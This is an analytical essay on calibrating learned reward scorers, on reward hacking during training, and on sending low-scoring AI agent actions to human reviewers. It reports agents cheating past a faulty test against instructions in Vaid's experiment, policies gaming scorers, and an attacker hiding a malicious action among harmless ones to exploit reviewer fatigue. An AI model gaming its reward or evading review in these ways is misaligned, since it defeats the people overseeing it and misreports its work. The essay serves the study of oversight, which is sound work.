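A policy can improve under a badly calibrated reward, so better accuracy after training is weak evidence that the scores are well calibrated. In *PRO-CUA*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) used two different scorers to train agents to use websites. One gave an average reward of about 0.5 and the other more than 0.7, but the agents' success rates were almost the same, at 36.8% and 36.6%. The training method, GRPO, rewards each attempt relative to the average of a group of attempts from the same starting point. If a scorer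 overrates every attempt in the group by the same amount, these relative rewards don't change.

In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor reported a scorer's calibration on the policy's own answers while the policy was training. The scorer is a 27-billion-parameter model that returns a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question, such as whether the final answer is correct. They calibrated it once, on 1,024 graded answers from four other models, and then left it unchanged. They work for FuturixAI, which built the scorer, so an independent replication would be valuable.

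The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight attempts at each of 32 mathematics problems in every training step, for a total of 25,600 attempts over 100 steps. The reward was the scorer's probability that the final answer was correct, so this run tested a value for finished solutions, not for the individual steps within them. For comparison, a second run used a "softmax judge", which takes its probabilities directly from the next-token predictions of the same underlying model.

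| | Calibrated scorer | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE during training | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average score minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| MATH500 accuracy after training (72.2% before) | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The policy showed no sign of exploiting the scorer's errors. Exploitation should have raised the average score relative to the true accuracy, but the scorer remained slightly underconfident throughout. The policy's solutions got about a quarter longer, but so did those of a policy trained on the answer key, which reached 76.9%. A policy trained on random rewards reached only 72.8%, so the scorer's judgements caused most of the improvement. However, the calibration figures come from two separate runs, so the two scorers were rating different answers.

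Calibration was worse in another run of 50 training steps, on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. The reward in this run also gave wrong answers partial credit for the steps before their first error. The scorer gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

The scores still had an AUROC of 0.89, but a fixed cut-off would be risky. The scorer gave 65% of the right answers a score above 0.5 and classified 9–10% of the wrong ones as correct. If both figures use the same cut-off, a system that released answers scoring above 0.5 would release about 19 in every 100, and 8 of those 19 would be wrong.

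Gaming probably didn't cause this overconfidence, because the share of wrong answers judged correct stayed steady throughout the run. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the calibration data, which had a more ordinary mix of difficulty, and suggest recalibrating on about 100 graded hard answers. They didn't test this on hard mathematics, but recalibrating on 100 graded answers to programming problems reduced the scorer's ECE there from 0.142 to 0.090.

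Training also depends more on a learned reward when problems are hard. If all eight attempts are wrong, an answer key gives each 0 and the policy learns nothing. A learned scorer gives them different scores, so training favours the highest-scoring wrong attempt. This helps if that attempt came closest to a correct solution, but encourages the policy to game the scorer if the attempt merely looks the most convincing.

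### What 100 steps on a small model can show

The 100-step run shows that a calibration fitted to other models' answers can carry over to a new policy and hold while that policy improves by nearly five points. It also suggests that the fastest kinds of gaming are unlikely for this scorer, since the quickest failures in the earlier table took fewer than 50 steps.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment can't rule out that a policy would learn to game the scorer with more training. Three of the five failures in the table took 150 training steps or more, including the only one with a policy of similar size to theirs. Their scorer was also about 15 times larger than the policy. A small policy may be unable to find errors in a much larger scorer, but developers of the strongest models have no larger model to use as a scorer. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained each policy only once and only on mathematics,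 and they acknowledge these limits.

There is less evidence on step judgements. For 800 failed answers, Agnihotri and Kapoor restarted the untrained policy just before and just after the step the scorer had marked as the first error. The policy succeeded 13.3% of the time from before that step and 6.9% from after it, whereas the two rates were almost the same for a random step. The scorer was therefore finding real mistakes, but this doesn't show that its step probabilities stay calibrated as the policy changes.

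### Why rewarding only right answers can damage confidence

Many developers avoid learned scorers and instead give the policy a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This removes the scorer's errors from training but can make the policy's own confidence less accurate. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0, so even an unlikely guess is rewarded more than abstaining. The reward also ignores any confidence the policy states, so nothing in training keeps that confidence accurate.

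In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on HotpotQA questions after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them, and also tested it on six other question sets.

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tests, ECE | Other tests, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
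| None, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training on right answers alone, the model's confidence no longer indicated which of its answers were right (AUROC 0.50). Its calibration error fell on HotpotQA and rose elsewhere, but in both cases it matched the share of questions the model got wrong, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the others. A model that stated 100% confidence every time would produce the same results. The calibration error on HotpotQA fell because the model got more answers right.

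### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

The last row of the table comes from a reward that subtracts a Brier penalty. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the policy states, then

$$R = y-(q-y)^2.$$

Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
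| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

The policy's expected reward is highest when it states the true probability $p$ that its answer is right. That reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the policy still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a policy could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With the full reward, this earns 0, compared with 0.49 for the honest answer above. Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic penalty wouldn't prevent this, because it has no upper limit. An answer with an even chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

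The calibration reward worked well on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tests, the expected calibration error (ECE) was still large, at 0.21.

Later results were less favourable. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, applied the same kind of reward to a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length. The ECE of the model's stated confidence averaged 0.189 over five mathematics tests. Changing the weight of the Brier penalty improved either accuracy or calibration but made the other worse. Damani and colleagues proved that the two needn't conflict for a policy that maximises the reward, but real training may leave a policy well below that maximum.

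Wang and colleagues' own method, RLCM, trains the model's confidence during the reasoning as well as at the end. They interrupt each solution at several points, make the model answer immediately several times at each one, and record the share of right answers. They train a probe on the model's activations to predict that share, and keep updating it as the model changes so that it is less likely to go out of date. The model gets an extra reward when the probe gives higher values at points where at least half the answers are right than at the other points.

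With a new probe fitted to each model, RLCM had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.091, compared with 0.101 for the original model and 0.130 for a model trained only on right answers. RLCM's accuracy was 61.8%, close to the 62.1% for the model trained only on right answers. Supervision at intermediate points seems to have been important. On AIME 2024, a Brier penalty on only the probe's final value gave an ECE of 0.224, while the same penalty at intermediate points gave 0.064, close to RLCM's 0.061.

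The RLCM reward doesn't favour accurate probabilities. If the true success rates at two points are 0.6 and 0.4, values of 0.9 and 0.1 get a higher reward than the correct ones. Calibration depends on the probe's separate training on observed success rates. The values also estimate the chance that the model would be right if it answered now, not the chance that it will eventually succeed.

### Keeping a separate scorer out of training

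Developers could instead train the policy on one signal and keep a second scorer to decide when the model should abstain or ask for help. Since the second scorer never affects the reward, training doesn't directly favour text that exploits its errors.

Damani and colleagues' separate classifier gives some support to this approach. They trained it on the finished policy's answers, and it had an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA, where the policy's stated confidence was uninformative. In a similar experiment on mathematics, it reached 0.78, compared with 0.67 for a policy trained with the calibration reward. In both experiments, the classifier did worse than the policy trained with the calibration reward on unfamiliar tests, and it requires running a second large model.

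A separate signal can also expose gaming. Cheng and colleagues recorded whether answers were right without using this in the reward. They detected the gaming at training step 270 because correctness fell sharply while the step scores rose. For tasks without an answer key, a held-out scorer could detect gaming as long as its errors differ from those of the scorer used for training. Two scorers built from the same base model and labels may overrate the same text.

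The protection weakens if developers choose between models by the held-out score. Suppose they train 20 equally accurate versions of a policy, and the scorer's estimates of their accuracy have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 3.7 points too high on average. If the scorer overrates tidy working, the chosen version will also tend to write tidily. Choosing once among 20 versions selects for the scorer's errors far less than rewarding 25,600 attempts does, but the effect builds up when developers repeatedly adjust the training and keep whatever scores best. They can get an unbiased estimate of the chosen version's accuracy by grading a new sample of its answers.

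The scorer can also influence training through the actions it triggers. Suppose a low value stops an attempt, and a stopped attempt receives no reward. Further training on final rewards would then favour text that keeps the value above the cut-off, even though the value is not part of the reward. Developers can avoid this by switching off the stopping rule during training.

A held-out scorer still goes out of date as the policy changes, so it needs recalibrating on new graded answers. If the scorer can't distinguish some of the new policy's mistakes from sound work, it needs retraining on that policy's attempts.

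## Would low values send the right cases to human reviewers?

A team whose agents take thousands of actions a day can't check them all by hand, yet *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Teams could reduce this work by sending reviewers only the actions with the lowest step values, but the reviewers would then miss any errors that didn't get low values.

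### Which errors get low values

These invented examples concern an agent that manages a shop's customer records.

| Kind of error | Example | Likely success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure | The agent tries to merge two incompatible databases and loses some orders | 0.25 |
| Confident mistake | It refunds customers in dollars when they paid in euros | 0.95 |
| Forbidden success | It puts customers' addresses in a public folder so that a courier can read them | 0.97 |

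A cut-off on low values would catch failures the scorer predicts but miss mistakes it scores highly. Even with a perfect scorer, it would also miss cases where the model succeeds at something it isn't allowed to do. In the courier example, the courier gets the addresses, so the task succeeds and the high value is correct.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents succeeded by forbidden means. The agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests, but one test was faulty and correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. With one OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

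Vaid didn't test step values, but a value trained on passing these faulty tests would rate the cheats highly and correct code poorly, because correct code fails the tests. Sending the lowest-scoring programs to human reviewers would then give them mostly honest work and let the cheats through without review. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so they were easy to spot for a reviewer that looked for them.

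A step scorer could also check whether an action is allowed if people labelled its training examples as allowed or forbidden. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes step verifiers that could assess whether an action is safe "given the current plan" as well as whether a step follows from earlier work. The permission score should stay separate from the success probability. Averaging 0.97 for success and 0.05 for permission gives 0.51, which might not be low enough to trigger a review.

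### A queue of 500 cases

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, 100 of them contain serious errors, and people review the 500 with the lowest values. If those 500 include 60 of the errors, 12% of the reviewed cases are real errors, 440 are false alarms, and the other 40 errors go unreviewed. The table shows what happens when errors are rarer or when the scorer gives more of the errors high values.

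| Situation | Errors | Errors in the queue | Share of the queue that is real | Errors that pass unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 60 | 12% | 40 |
| Errors ten times rarer | 10 | 6 | 1.2% | 4 |
| More confident errors | 100 | 20 | 4% | 80 |
| 500 actions chosen at random | 100 | 5 | 1% | 95 |

When errors are ten times rarer, the scorer still ranks them equally well, but reviewers read 83 cases for each error they find, instead of 8.

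Only better discrimination, not better calibration, would bring more of the 40 missed errors into the review queue. The values in the original example could already be perfectly calibrated, averaging 0.88 for the 500 reviewed actions and about 0.996 for the other 9,500. A 0.4% chance of error across 9,500 actions adds up to about 40 errors.

Catching 60 of the 100 errors is also optimistic. It requires an AUROC of about 0.92 if the values of right and wrong actions follow bell curves of equal width. Shaikh's estimate of success on Python tasks reached an AUROC of 0.76, which would put only about 25 of the errors in the queue.

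AUROC can also mislead because it measures the whole ranking, while a review queue uses only the bottom. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tested this on peer reviews of language-research papers, where 4.8% of the comments contained a factual error. The 5% of comments that its system ranked most suspicious were two to three times as likely as random ones to contain an error. About 10–14% of them did, close to the 12% in the example, but they included only 10–15% of all the errors. GPT-5.5, scoring each comment as a whole, had a similar AUROC but did little better than random flagging.

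False alarms are less of a problem when errors are common. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers. The checker found 60% of the mistakes that researchers had planted, the same share as in the example, but when it looked for mistakes already in the papers, 83% of its flags were right. The 60 papers in that second check had more than four confirmed mistakes each.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a real review queue at Google DeepMind. An AI rater judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Its confidence was the level of agreement among up to 50 attempts, not a step value. People reviewed the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less. Their majority verdict was right on 71.3% of these sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the human verdicts for these sentences raised overall accuracy from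 87.7% to 89.3%. Sending people 280 random sentences instead would have lowered it to about 86.7%, because the AI was more accurate than people on the full set.

These results are good evidence that low confidence can be used to find the cases where human review helps. But they imply that only about 111 of the AI's 236 errors were in the queue. Even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%, because the other 125 errors never reached them.

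Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

### Random audits of high-scoring cases

By reviewing the 500 flagged cases, the team can learn how many flags were false, but not how many errors are in the other 9,500. If it retrains the scorer only on reviewed cases, the new data will also leave out most of the mistakes that scored high, and the scorer may keep overrating them. The team has to review a random sample of high-scoring cases as well. AlphaGo Zero's developers did something similar when they had the program play a tenth of its games to the end without resigning.

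A small audit can miss every error. With 40 errors among 9,500 actions, a random sample of 100 has a 66% chance of containing none. If the team repeats this audit for ten batches of 10,000 actions, it should find about four errors among the 1,000 actions it checks. Finding four would give a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 97 missed errors per batch. That range is wide, but without audits the team would have no estimate.

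Auditing risky actions more often makes better use of reviewers' time. To estimate the total number of missed errors, the team weights each error it finds by the chance $\pi_i$ that the audit would select that case:

$$\hat M=\sum_{\text{errors found}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

If the team audits 20% of payments and 1% of other actions, each error it finds in a payment counts as 5 errors, and each error it finds elsewhere counts as 100.

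Auditors miss errors too. The team can measure how often by planting known errors among the cases. If auditors catch 40% of the planted errors, the sample probably contained about ten real errors, of which they found four. This estimate assumes that planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar combination for the US food-assistance programme. AI flagged suspicious cases, and ordinary review continued for the rest. The ordinary review could find types of error that the AI could not detect. The flagged cases got no second review, so any error the first reviewer did not correct remained.

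### How people use machine confidence

A reviewer still has to notice the errors in the queue. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. At that rate, reviewers would catch 15 to 20 of the 60 errors in the queue.

People are also poor at judging a language model's answers from its explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answers were right. When they saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence, which they didn't see. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

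The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. People's estimates were better in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were not. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. Warning reviewers that an answer may be wrong helps little if they don't know enough to correct it.

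Jain and colleagues let reviewers look facts up and tested which kinds of AI assistance helped them with the low-confidence sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised the reviewers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. Showing the verdict together with the AI's confidence made reviewers significantly less accurate when the verdict was wrong. With majority voting, the evidence raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

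Once the reviewers had more experience, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence reduced their accuracy. It may therefore be better to use a step value to select cases without showing the value to the reviewer. Mixing the random audits into the same queue, without labels, would also keep reviewers from assuming that every case had scored low.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that an AI system's certainty affected people's confidence in their own decisions more than the correctness of its advice did. The partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation an effect explains, was 0.12 for certainty and 0.03 for correctness. Still, high certainty raised people's confidence by only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

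### Silence and false alarms

A case without a flag may seem safe to a reviewer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw a coding agent on short Python tasks. Some of its programs had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

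In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tested or inspected the code further instead of just accepting the passing check, but they often reran an existing example or simply asked the agent to check its own work. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although each group had only six or seven people.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a failed check, but 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. This is weak evidence because the second group had only six people. The study also had no condition without automatic checks, so it can't show how much passing checks made people less careful.

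False alarms may wear down attention as well. In the original queue, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 88% of the time, and with errors ten times rarer, 98.8% of the time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. The chance of catching a dangerous action after $\ell$ reviews is

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the number of cases the reviewer can read before tiring. With $C=25$, reliability falls to its minimum of 0.2 by the 65th case. If one such person read all 500 cases in the queue without a break, they would catch only about 16 of the 60 errors, assuming the errors were spread evenly. Twenty fresh reviewers with 25 cases each would catch them all.

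Turan applied this model to 125 actions by coding agents. Sending all of them to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 42% when the system sent only 64% of the actions. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a system that sent most routine actions to review, and never against a more selective one.

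Turan assumed the fatigue curve behind these results and didn't fit it to data from people. The results show that more review can be worse if people tire this way, but not how many cases a real reviewer can handle. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how approval rates change with fatigue and rotating reviewers between tasks. It also recommends that people not give approvals they benefit from.

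### Pointing reviewers to the faulty step

Step values could also save reviewers time within each case, because a sharp drop suggests where to look. Several studies have tested other aids for checking written reasoning.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked solutions to school arithmetic problems. The error detection rate was 85.6% for people who saw the solution as an interactive graph and 73.5% for those who saw plain text. The graph group was also faster, averaging 57.9 seconds per problem against 64.7. The graph made the solution easier to follow without marking any step as suspicious.

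*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that marks suspicious steps using fact checks and formal logic. One user traced a wrong answer through a 97-step solution to a borrowing mistake in subtraction. Sixteen users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors, but the researchers didn't measure whether it made them faster or more accurate than plain text did.

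The tool also raised many false alarms. About 44% of them arose when it misjudged an early step and then flagged the steps that depended on it. Step values may similarly stay low after one mistaken drop. Highlighting only the first large drop in the interface would give the reviewer fewer lines to check.

Highlights can speed up checking without making it reliable. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the facts used in a solution cut checking time from about 62 to 47 seconds. But people with highlights recognised only 54.8% of the wrong answers as wrong, slightly better than chance. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), highlighting code to which the model had given a low probability barely changed how much of that code programmers kept (73.9% with highlights, 76.8% without). Highlighting the code that programmers were predicted to edit did affect their behaviour.

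None of these studies highlighted drops in a learned step value. A direct test would compare reviewers shown no highlight, a highlight on the faulty step or a highlight on a sound one. The last condition matters because a success probability can drop at a correct step on a hard problem, and a reviewer who checks only that step could miss a mistake elsewhere.

### Step values as one layer of oversight

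The best argument for using step values is that other checks can catch what they miss. In the original example, the queue finds 12 times as many errors as random review for the same number of cases read. If a second check with different weaknesses caught half of the 40 errors the queue misses, only 20 would pass both. Low values can also be used to pause an agent before an action takes effect, which a review of finished work can't do.

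*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found that different AI reviewers miss different errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would also add up when a team combines several checks.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Omissions may be hard for step values to catch too, because a skipped safety check leaves no line to score. A written list of required steps would be a more direct way to catch them.

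Sending reviewers only the actions with low values may let the most harmful errors through. Cheats that pass the tests get high values, and a policy trained against the scorer can learn to produce more of them. A working review queue can also give the impression that people are supervising all 10,000 actions when they read only 500. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become a reflex long before any particular failure gets through.

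A queue based only on values also doesn't account for the harm an error would do. Suppose one action has a value of 0.98 and would cost $100,000 if it failed, and another has a value of 0.50 and would cost $100. Their expected losses are $2,000 and $50, but the queue would send only the second to a person. Ranking by expected loss corrects this, provided the values near 1 are accurate. If the first action's true chance of success were 0.998, its expected loss would be only $200.

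A team would need graded results from several hundred similar high-scoring actions to tell those two probabilities apart. In 500 cases, it would expect about 10 failures if the probability of success were 0.98, and about 1 if it were 0.998. Some actions are too rare for this, and it makes sense to require a person's approval for the irreversible ones, however high they score.
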